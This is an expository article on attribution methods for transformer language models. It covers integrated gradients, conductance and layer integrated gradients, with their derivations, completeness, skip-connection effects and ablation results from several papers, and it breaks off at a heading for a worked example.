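# Layer integrated gradients and conductance in transformer language models

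## Integrated gradients and the parts of a transformer

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It divides the output among the input features, and each feature's share is called its attribution score. Three researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016 and 2017 and applied it to image, text and chemistry models. Later work applied the same calculation to hidden layers and single hidden units. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, the internal layout determines what such a calculation can measure.

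### Attribution, baseline and target output

A neural network is a function whose weights are set by training. Once trained, it turns a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into other numbers by fixed arithmetic. Most networks produce many numbers at once. A classifier produces a score for every class, and a language model produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. These raw scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution explains one number at a time, so the user has to pick a target output $F(x)$. Both logits and probabilities are common targets, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). The two can lead to different attribution scores, because a token's probability also rises when the logit of a rival token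 falls.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to a baseline $x'$. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of the features. It is needed because attribution works like blame, where people compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline for images is usually a black picture. For text it is often the all-zero embedding, where an embedding is the vector of numbers that represents a token. The zero vector does not correspond to any valid text, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. They also recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself.

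Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other possible baselines, including the average input, a sample from the training data and, for text, a paraphrase. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a score is meaningful only relative to the choices behind it. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect, because a gradient-based score describes how an output compares with a reference and predicts the result of an intervention only under further assumptions.

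### Saturation

The simplest candidate for an attribution score comes from linear models. If $F(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, then $w_i x_i$ is plainly the contribution of feature $i$. In a nonlinear network the gradient $\partial F / \partial x_i$, the slope of the output in the direction of feature $i$, takes the place of $w_i$, and its product with $x_i$ gives a score. The trouble is that a slope describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable,

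$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, and $x$ is the only feature that could be responsible. But the function has saturated at $x = 2$, so its slope there is zero, and both the gradient and the gradient times the input give $x$ a score of 0.

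Large networks saturate too. For *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan gradually brightened thirty random ImageNet photographs from black to full intensity and recorded the score of the top label in the image classifier Inception. The score flattened out for every photograph, and for most at about a fifth of full intensity. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers flattened too, so the softmax was not the only cause. In a photograph of a camera, the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out parts of those regions raised the score for "reflex camera" from 0.9938 to 0.9966. The researchers hypothesize that the gradient of an important feature shrinks once the network has learned the feature well, which would make saturation normal in good models.

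### The formula and its completeness

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the input by the average slope on the way there. All features move together in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and feature $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. In the example above, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

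This is an instance of completeness: the scores always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof takes one line, by the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i)\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha = F(x) - F(x').$$

The proof works for any smooth path between the same two points, not just a straight one. The scores always have the same sum, but different paths may divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Along the straight path, $x_1$ is always smaller than $x_2$, so it gets the entire score of 1. Another method, which switches the features on one after the other and averages over both orders, gives each feature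 one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that path methods are the only ones to satisfy completeness together with three other axioms. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this is false if no feature may reverse direction along a path. The 2017 argument relies on an economics theorem about sharing the cost of a project, which assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks meet neither condition. Lundstrom and colleagues recover the result by adding an axiom that no feature may get a negative score where moving features towards the input never lowers the output. The case for integrated gradients as the one correct method is therefore weaker than the 2017 paper suggested,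 though the method still satisfies completeness.

### Computing the integral

In practice a sum over $m$ points, known as a Riemann sum, replaces the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Potts's teaching slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*, break the computation into five steps: choose the fractions, build the interpolated inputs, compute a gradient at each, average the gradients, and multiply by the distance from the baseline. For the saturating function above, the true value is 1; five points give a score of 0.8, and 101 points give 0.99.

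Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to approximate the integral within 5 percent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because the network was highly nonlinear. They recommend adding up the scores, comparing the total with $F(x) - F(x')$, and using more points if the two differ. Some recent language-model work uses more than 300 points. The final calculation in *XU-RS* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a measure of a model's uncertainty, used 512 points for each of 123 references and 2,048 for each of the remaining five.

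*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap this check measures, between the total score and $F(x) - F(x')$, is exactly the numerical error of the path integral. A small gap is necessary for accurate scores but does not guarantee them, because a score that is too high for one feature can cancel one that is too low for another. The check is also less useful for some newer estimators. *IG-Lens* (2026) replaces the Riemann sum with a formula whose terms add up to the right total for any number of points, so a correct total can't be used to tell whether there were too few points.

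For text, each $x_i$ is one coordinate of one token's embedding, which has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Summing the scores over a token's coordinates gives a score for the token and preserves completeness. Some researchers instead take the norm of the vector of scores, but this discards the sign, and the token scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

### The route of a token through a transformer

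A transformer starts by cutting the text into tokens and looking up an embedding for each, a vector of $d$ numbers. In the smallest model of Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, $d$ is 4,096. From then on the network keeps one vector at every token position, and a stack of layers (32 in that model) revises these vectors. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block computes an update and adds it to what was there before. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for Llama models as

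$$\mathbf{H}_{i+1} = \mathbf{H}_i + \mathcal{F}_i\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{H}_i)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{H}_i$ holds the vectors at all positions before block $i$, $\mathcal{F}_i$ is the block, and RMSNorm is a rescaling.

The running vector at a position, called the residual stream, is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Whatever one block adds stays there until another block cancels it. Sun and colleagues found an extreme case in Llama 2 7B, where the fourth of 64 blocks adds very large values to a few coordinates at a few tokens and the 62nd block adds their negatives.

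The attention block moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and uses these to form a weighted sum of the values. A final matrix maps this sum back to $d$ numbers for the residual stream.

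The feed-forward block works on each position separately. In the plain form that Ferrando and colleagues describe, it computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_u n_u \mathbf{w}_u, \qquad n_u = g(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{v}_u),$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function and $\mathbf{v}_u$ and $\mathbf{w}_u$ are learned vectors. Each $n_u$ is the activation of one neuron, and $\mathbf{w}_u$ is what that neuron adds to the stream when it is active. Llama models use a variant, SwiGLU, in which $n_u$ is the product of two such projections, only one of which passes through a nonlinearity. Neurons outnumber the coordinates of the stream, usually by three or four to one. They are also better objects for interpretation one at a time. A change of axes would leave the behaviour of the model intact if it rotated the residual stream and every matrix connected to it, so a single coordinate of the stream has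 no special standing. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron by itself and rules out such a rotation there.

Normalisation keeps the vectors at a manageable scale. RMSNorm rescales a vector $\mathbf{h}$ to $\sqrt{d}\,\mathbf{h}/\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert$; the older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of its entries. Llama models normalise the input of each block. Early transformers normalised the stream itself after each block, so the stream was no longer a plain sum of block outputs.

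RMSNorm gives the same result for $\mathbf{h}$ and $\alpha\mathbf{h}$ at any positive $\alpha$, except when $\alpha\mathbf{h}$ is so small that the constant added to the denominator matters. On a path that starts at the zero embedding, the first attention block of a Llama model therefore receives the same vectors along nearly the whole path, and its output changes only near the baseline. The rest of the path changes only the size of the embedding relative to that output. A sum over evenly spaced points can easily miss the change near the baseline.

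Tests of integrated gradients on language models have produced conflicting results. *GrAInS* (2025) found it more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, in both language and vision-language models. In *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave outsized scores to the earliest tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the prediction. The paper links this failure to attention sinks, which are early tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. It scored each token by the length of a vector, so the result does not carry over directly to signed, summed scores, but it is a good reason to distrust the zero baseline in this setting.

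### Where the output comes from

After the last block, a Llama model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, which yields logits at every position. Llama is a decoder, so a mask blocks attention to later positions, and the logits at a position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The model predicts the next token from the logits at the last position. If the target is a logit at an earlier position, every token after that position gets a score of exactly zero.

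BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is an encoder in which every position can attend to the positions on both sides of it. Each input vector is the sum of a token embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding, whereas Llama models encode word order by rotating the queries and keys. BERT puts a special classification token before the text, and for a task such as sentiment analysis, a small classifier uses the final vector at that token's position. Tagging words uses the final vector of each word, and predicting masked words uses the final vectors at the masked positions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls the single classification vector a suboptimal bottleneck because it leaves out useful information held in other positions and earlier layers. A word can still affect the prediction when its own final vector goes unused, because attention may have copied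 its information to the classification position several layers earlier.

### Splitting the network at a layer

To study the inside of a network, Lundstrom and colleagues cut it in two at a chosen layer and write

$$F(x) = G(H(x)).$$

$H$ maps the input to the layer's hidden activations, and $G$ maps those activations to the target output. In a transformer, the natural place to split the model is the residual stream between two layers, at all positions together, because everything later depends on the input only through those vectors. If the split is at the neurons of a single feed-forward block, $G$ also needs the residual stream, which carries the embedding and all earlier updates past those neurons.

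*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) uses a small network to show that saturation also occurs at the hidden layer. The hidden unit computes $y = H(x) = 2x$, and the output is $G(y) = \min(y, 1)$ (the paper prints max, but its numbers require min). As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the hidden unit goes from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1. All of the input's effect passes through the hidden unit, but the slope of $G$ at $y = 2$ is zero, so a plain gradient attributes nothing to the unit.

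The split leads to three questions, each with its own method. Integrated gradients shows which input tokens mattered, using $F$ alone with the embeddings as features. Conductance shows which hidden units carried the effect, and it requires both halves. A unit's conductance is the part of the integrated-gradients attribution that flows through it as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. Layer integrated gradients shows what the rest of the network did with a given hidden state, using only $G$. It treats the hidden layer as the input and moves its activations in a straight line. Conductance and layer integrated gradients can give the same unit different scores because the hidden state generally follows a curve when the input moves in a straight line.

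## Conductance: the attribution that passes through a hidden unit

In integrated gradients, the score of an input feature depends on the slope of the output with respect to that feature, averaged along a straight path. A hidden layer splits this slope into parts. If $F(x) = G(H(x))$ and $h_j$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

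Each term describes how feature $i$ affects the output by changing unit $j$. Dhamdhere and colleagues obtained conductance by integrating each term separately instead of summing them first.

### The per-input and total forms

Let $x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ be the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input. The conductance of unit $j$ for feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

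with both derivatives evaluated at $x(\alpha)$. This is the part of the feature's integrated-gradients score that reaches the output by way of unit $j$. Summing over the features gives the total conductance of the unit:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}_i(x).$$

The total form measures how important a unit is for a prediction, and the per-input form helps explain what the unit responds to. Either can be summed over a group of units, such as a convolutional filter, which responds to the same pattern at many places.

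Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the per-input form to the image network Inception by scaling each pixel of a picture by its conductance through one filter. In pictures of unrelated objects, one early filter highlighted glare and a later one highlighted red areas. They also studied a convolutional network that rates the sentiment of reviews. For the input "this is not good", three filters had high conductance, mainly from the words "not good". They then ran about 4,000 sentences through the network and looked at those with high conductance for the same filters. They found negations and qualified praise, along with some stray errors. A different set of filters responded to "not bad", and these were more focused on negation. They concluded that the network has filters dedicated to negation, but they based this on a short list of example sentences, not a count.

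### Completeness, linearity and insensitivity

Conductance inherits completeness from integrated gradients. Adding up the conductances of all units in a layer puts the chain-rule sum back together inside the integral:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \sum_j \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

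The proof assumes that the input affects the output only through the units in the sum. This assumption is false for many sets of units in a transformer, as shown below.

Linearity applies to networks whose output is a weighted sum of hidden units, $F = a h_1 + b h_2$. The slope with respect to $h_1$ is $a$ at every point of the path, so it comes out of the integral, leaving only the total change in $h_1$. Conductance therefore gives each unit the intuitive score, its weight times its total change, which is $a\,(h_1(x) - h_1(x'))$ for $h_1$ and $b\,(h_2(x) - h_2(x'))$ for $h_2$.

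Conductance satisfies insensitivity, which means that a unit has zero conductance if changing the unit never changes the output or if changing the inputs never changes the unit. In the first case $\partial G/\partial h_j$ is zero everywhere, and in the second every $\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ is zero, so the product inside the integral is zero either way.

### A path integral over the unit's own activation

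The total form is slow to compute as written because it needs the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operators to TensorFlow, and the slow computation limited one of their experiments to 100 images. Lundstrom and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the software, which is built to compute the gradient of one output with respect to many inputs rather than a full matrix of derivatives.

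Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the matrix is unnecessary. On the straight path, $x_i - x'_i$ is the rate at which feature $i$ changes, $dx_i/d\alpha$. Moving this factor and the sum over features inside the integral gives

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\right) d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

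By the chain rule, the expression in brackets is the unit's rate of change along the path, so the individual inputs no longer appear in the formula. Total conductance is therefore a path integral in the space of hidden activations. It multiplies the output's sensitivity to the unit by the change in the unit's activation at each point on the path, and sums the products.

To compute it, take $n$ equal steps from the baseline to the input, with $x^{(k)} = x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')$, and add up gradient times activation step:

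$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial h_j}\,\Big(h_j(x^{(k)}) - h_j(x^{(k-1)})\Big).$$

A forward pass at each point gives the activations, and a backward pass gives the gradients for every unit in the layer. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does for ordinary integrated gradients.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula without calling it conductance, and credit the idea to a 2019 study of a retina model. They timed the computation on Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.44 billion parameters. Ten steps on a 128-token text took about 8 seconds, compared with 0.72 seconds for a method that needs only one gradient.

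The Captum library also computes conductance for whole layers. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) scores each block of a model by the mean absolute value of its conductances. Taking absolute values discards the signs, so the scores no longer satisfy completeness, and a block whose positive and negative effects cancel can still score highly.

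The faster formula gives only total conductance. Lundstrom and colleagues extended it to a chosen group of inputs, such as a patch of an image. At each point on the path, they move only the inputs in the patch by a small step, measure how much each hidden unit changes, and multiply by the gradient as before. They tested this on a photograph of two traffic lights, scoring the units of one convolutional layer for the patch around the right-hand light. Setting the top 1 percent of units to zero moved the integrated-gradients scores to the left-hand light, and the model's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. When they instead chose the top 1 percent by conductance for the whole image, confidence fell to 0.939 and the scores scattered. Scoring by patch had therefore identified units tied to one region, not just units that mattered in general.

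The path integral also shows that a unit's score depends on its whole journey. As Lundstrom and colleagues point out, an activation may rise and fall on the way even though every input moves steadily in one direction. Consider two units $h_1 = 4x(1-x)$ and $h_2 = x$, with the output $h_1 h_2$ and $x$ going from 0 to 1. The activation of $h_1$ starts at 0, rises to 1 and returns to 0. Its conductance is

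$$\int_0^1 x\,(4 - 8x)\, dx = -\tfrac{2}{3},$$

because $h_2$, which sets the output's sensitivity to $h_1$, is larger during the fall than during the rise. The conductance of $h_2$ is $+\tfrac{2}{3}$, and the two add up to the output's total change of zero. So a unit can have a sizeable conductance even if its final activation equals its baseline activation, and resetting it to the baseline would change nothing.

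### The argument for letting the input set the path

A path integral over hidden activations can follow many routes between the same endpoints. Layer integrated gradients uses the simplest, a straight line. In the ICLR 2019 version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the route should depend on the part of the network below the hidden layer.

Lundstrom and colleagues start from three requirements for scoring hidden units: completeness, linearity in $G$, and a score of zero for any unit that never affects $G$. For functions on a bounded grid of discrete points, they prove that every method meeting all three is a path integral or a weighted average of path integrals. They only conjecture a similar result for the continuous functions that neural networks compute.

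Partition consistency is a further requirement that affects the choice of path. If the inputs fall into separate groups, and each group feeds its own group of hidden units, then the scores of each hidden group should add up to the total score of the inputs that feed it. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that no single path chosen without regard to $H$ can always satisfy this requirement when the inputs are scored by integrated gradients.

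Their counterexample uses the product $x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients gives each input one half. Now let the hidden units be $h_1 = x_1^2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, so that the output is $\sqrt{h_1}\,h_2$. Each unit depends on one input only and should also get one half. On the straight line $h_1 = h_2 = t$, however, the score of $h_1$ is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{2\sqrt{t}}\; t\; dt = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

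and $h_2$ gets the other two thirds. (The paper prints $2/3$ for $h_1$ because it drops a factor of one half, but the argument survives the correction.) Conductance follows the route the input actually produces, $h_1 = \alpha^2$ and $h_2 = \alpha$, and gives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{2\alpha}\;\alpha\;(2\alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This is a good argument against ignoring the lower layers, but it doesn't prove that conductance is the only acceptable method. Dhamdhere and colleagues say that a proof of uniqueness would need another axiom, since partition consistency applies only to networks that divide in this way. In a transformer, the tokens and the later hidden units generally can't be paired off into separate groups, because attention mixes information across tokens from the first layer on. There, the axiom requires little more than completeness does.

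### Gradient times activation and internal influence

Before conductance, researchers often scored a hidden unit by its activation or by gradient times activation, $h_j \cdot \partial F/\partial h_j$, computed only at the input. Activation alone doesn't show whether a unit raised or lowered the output. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, but the weights after it can make its effect on the output negative.

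Gradient times activation has a sign, but it fails when the network saturates. In the earlier example with $y = 2x$ and $z = \min(y, 1)$, where $x$ goes from 0 to 1, it gives the hidden unit $2 \times 0 = 0$. Conductance covers the part of the path before saturation as well, and gives the unit the whole change in the output:

$$\int_0^{1/2} 1 \cdot 2\, dx + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0 \cdot 2\, dx = 1.$$

The opposite error is also possible. Let the hidden unit equal $x$ and the output be $\max(h - 1, 0)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input slightly above 1, say 1.01. The output rises by only 0.01, which is the unit's conductance. Its gradient times activation is 1.01, because the slope at the input is 1 and the method applies it to the whole activation. (Dhamdhere and colleagues put the input just below 1, where the slope is in fact zero and the example fails.)

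Melander and colleagues explain how the two methods are related. If the slope $\partial G/\partial h_j$ stays constant along the path, it can come out of the conductance integral, leaving

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\big(h_j(x) - h_j(x')\big).$$

With a baseline activation of zero, this is gradient times activation. That score, which takes less compute, is therefore exact when the rest of the network behaves linearly along the path, and it can be inaccurate to the extent that the slope changes.

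Leino and colleagues proposed another rival, internal influence, in 2018. It averages the gradient along the path but does not multiply by the unit's movement:

$$\mathrm{IntInf}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha.$$

Internal influence leaves out the hidden unit's own change, which can reverse the sign. If the hidden unit is $-x$ and the output equals the unit, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The conductance is $-1$, but the internal influence is $+1$. Internal influence is useful for measuring how sensitive the output is to a unit, but it doesn't measure how much of the output's change came through that unit.

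### The first experiments

In the preprint of May 2018, Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the four methods by ablation on two networks. For Inception, they took 100 ImageNet validation images and selected the ten highest-scoring filters for each. They switched these filters off one at a time, recorded the drop in the top label's score before the softmax, and correlated the drops with the filters' scores. They ran a similar test with 100 sentences on the sentiment network, which has 256 filters.

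The researchers also tested whether filters that score highly for a class help to recognise new examples of it. They chose four sets of five ImageNet labels (one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two random). For each label, they used about 30 images to pick the filters and train a linear classifier on those filters, and about 20 to test it. The 2019 version adds a text task with 566 test questions, in which the classifier predicted whether the answer would be a number, a date, a yes or no, a string or a list.

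| Method | Ablation correlation, images | Ablation correlation, sentiment | Image accuracy, 5 / 20 filters (%) | Question accuracy, 5 / 20 filters (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5 / 60.5 | 54.2 / 92.1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9 / 84.4 | 73.2 / 91.4 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 | 48.5 / 72.5 | 80.6 / 91.5 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9 / 87.8 | 86.6 / 93.6 |

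Gradient times activation had the highest correlation in both ablation tests. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because they removed the filters one at a time. In their view, that amounts to computing a discrete gradient, so the test artificially favours a method based on the gradient at the input.

The objection is only partly convincing. Removing a unit is a large change, and the gradient describes a very small one. In the saturation example above, setting $y$ to zero lowers the output by 1, which matches the unit's conductance but not its gradient times activation. A correlation of 0.99 therefore suggests that the sentiment network responded almost linearly when a single filter was switched off. Conductance describes a different change, in which all units move together from the baseline. But for predicting the effect of removing one filter, gradient times activation worked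 better and took less computation on these two networks.

The evidence against internal influence is clearer. In the sentiment network, internal influence correlated negatively with the effect of ablation. The researchers attribute this to the missing scale factors, in particular to embeddings whose values were mostly negative. In Inception, when they removed filters in order of conductance, they had to remove an average of 3.7 out of 5,484 to change the prediction, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five images. They report no such count for gradient times activation.

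Conductance did best on average in the feature-selection tests, with its largest advantage when only five filters were used. Its margins were smaller with more filters, and with 15 filters internal influence scored slightly higher on the water vessels, at 72.0 percent against 70.7 percent. Each image test set held only about 100 pictures, so a difference of one or two percentage points equals about one or two pictures. The 2019 version omits the ablation study, and in its abstract Dhamdhere and colleagues base their case for conductance on comparisons with other methods, axioms and feature selection.

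Shrikumar and colleagues ran a different ablation test on a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They simultaneously reset the 10 percent of neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. The competing method was DeepLIFT, an earlier method that passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network by fixed rules and needs no integral.

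In the second convolutional layer, the mean absolute error was 255.5 for conductance and 145.7 for DeepLIFT with its default rules. In the first layer the gap was smaller, 457.9 against 422.2. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 did not help conductance. Multiplying the gradient at the input by the difference from the baseline did about as well as conductance, with errors of 255.3 in the second layer and 457.3 in the first, so integrating had no benefit on this network. The researchers still advise against this single-gradient method in general, because it fails under saturation. DeepLIFT ran in 15 seconds, against 564 for conductance with ten steps, although the researchers note that better batching would have narrowed the gap.

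Dhamdhere and colleagues are wary of DeepLIFT because its scores can depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. In their example, two hidden units hold $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the output is their product. For an input of $(1,1)$ and a baseline of $(0,0)$, DeepLIFT gives each unit one half. If the second unit is replaced by two units that each hold $\sqrt{x_2}$, the output is the same function and the first unit is unchanged, but the first unit's DeepLIFT score falls to one third. The first unit's conductance is one half in both networks.

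Lundstrom and colleagues later tested conductance on ResNet-152, a much deeper image network. They ranked units by their average conductance over the training images, then set them to zero in order of rank. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked units first quickly destroyed the model's accuracy, while removing the lowest-ranked first preserved accuracy better than a random order did. The order made little difference in the second-to-last layer, and the researchers suggest that importance is spread evenly there because the network has to distinguish 1,000 classes.

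### Skip connections and the full cut

Dhamdhere and colleagues state that completeness holds for "any single hidden layer". That is correct when every path from input to output passes through the layer. But a transformer adds each block's output to a residual stream that also runs past the block, so the chain-rule sum over the block's units lacks a term for the path around them.

A small example shows the effect. Let a block compute $m = x^2$, let the stream after it be $r = x + m$, and let the output be $F = r$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 2. The conductances of the block and of the stream after it are

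$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,m} = \int_0^1 1 \cdot 2x\, dx = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Cond}^{\,r} = \int_0^1 1 \cdot (1 + 2x)\, dx = 2.$$

The block carries 1 of the total change of 2, and the skip connection carries the other 1. The conductance of $m$ is correct, but it accounts for only the half that passes through the block. Adding the scores of $m$ and $r$ would give 3, because everything that passes through $m$ also passes through $r$ and is counted twice.

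Conductance scores add up to the whole change in the output only when the units form a full cut, meaning that every route from input to output passes through exactly one of them. The chain rule divides a unit's conductance among its incoming connections and also among its outgoing ones, so the amount entering a unit equals the amount leaving it, as with an electric current. Every full cut therefore has the same total. *Shapley Flow* (2020) proves a related result for a different attribution method, which scores the connections in a graph. Those scores stay consistent wherever one draws the boundary between inputs and output.

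In a transformer, the residual stream between two layers is a full cut if it includes all token positions. After the last layer, the stream at the position where the prediction is made is enough. The neurons of one feed-forward block or the attention heads of one layer are not a full cut because the residual stream bypasses them, so the sum is complete only when it includes the conductance of that stream.

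The usual numerical check compares the total score with $F(x) - F(x')$. At a full cut, a gap between them means that the sum used too few steps. At a feed-forward block, the gap also includes the attribution that bypasses the block, and using more steps will not remove that part.

Melander and colleagues note the same limitation in a vision transformer with 12 blocks. Removing all feed-forward neurons or all attention heads from a single block lowered the model's performance by only about 10 percent. This shows how well the model can work without any one block, but it does not measure how much attribution bypasses the block, since later blocks may make up for the loss.

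*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) traced the most influential route from each word to the model's prediction on grammar and sentiment tasks. At each layer, the route followed either the skip connection or a single attention head. Skip connections made up 75.4 percent of these choices. Because the search compared the skip connection with one head at a time, it may understate the influence of attention when several heads contribute together. Replacing the skip connections on these routes with all the attention heads of the same layer reduced accuracy to about chance.

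In the same study, Lu and colleagues compared conductance with internal influence inside BERT. For each method, they kept only the highest-scoring token positions at each layer and set the rest to zero. Accuracy over seven tasks ranged from 71 to 95 percent when they chose positions by conductance, from 49 to 71 percent by internal influence, and from 52 to 60 percent at random. Their own method reached 96 percent or more.

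A reduced model can score highly on this test without behaving like the original. On a task about matching pronouns to gender, the full model was right 73 percent of the time and the version reduced by conductance 95 percent. The selection had kept positions that favoured the correct answer and removed some that pushed the full model towards the wrong one.

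## Layer integrated gradients: treating a hidden layer as the input

Layer integrated gradients (layer IG) is ordinary integrated gradients with a hidden layer treated as the input. It integrates along a straight line from the hidden state the model computes for the baseline to the one it computes for the actual input. Conductance instead follows the path the hidden activations take as the input moves from the baseline to the actual input.

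### Definition and computation

Write the network as $F(x) = G(H(x))$ again, and let $h' = H(x')$ and $h = H(x)$ be the layer's activations for the baseline and for the actual input. The layer IG score of unit $j$ is

$$\mathrm{LIG}_j(x) = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G\big(h' + \alpha(h - h')\big)}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha .$$

The computation has four steps:

1. Run the model on the baseline and on the actual input, and record $h'$ and $h$.
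2. Choose $m$ points on the straight line from $h'$ to $h$.
3. Run only the later part of the network, $G$, from each point, and compute the gradient of the output with respect to every unit in the layer.
4. Average each unit's gradients and multiply by its total change, $h_j - h'_j$.

If the layer is a full cut, the scores add up to $G(h) - G(h')$, which equals $F(x) - F(x')$. The proof is the same as for ordinary integrated gradients, with $G$ in place of $F$.

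Conductance and layer IG are both cases of the general path formula that Lundstrom and colleagues give for attribution methods. For a path $\gamma$ that runs from $h'$ to $h$, the score of unit $j$ is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{d\gamma_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

Conductance uses $\gamma(\alpha) = H(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$, the path the hidden layer follows as the input moves from $x'$ to $x$. Layer IG uses the straight line $\gamma(\alpha) = h' + \alpha(h - h')$. Each unit changes at a constant rate along this line, so the rate $h_j - h'_j$ factors out of the integral.

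The two methods also require different amounts of computation. One set of runs along the input path yields conductance scores for every layer. Layer IG needs a separate set for each layer because each has its own straight-line path, although the runs are shorter for layers closer to the output.

### A worked example

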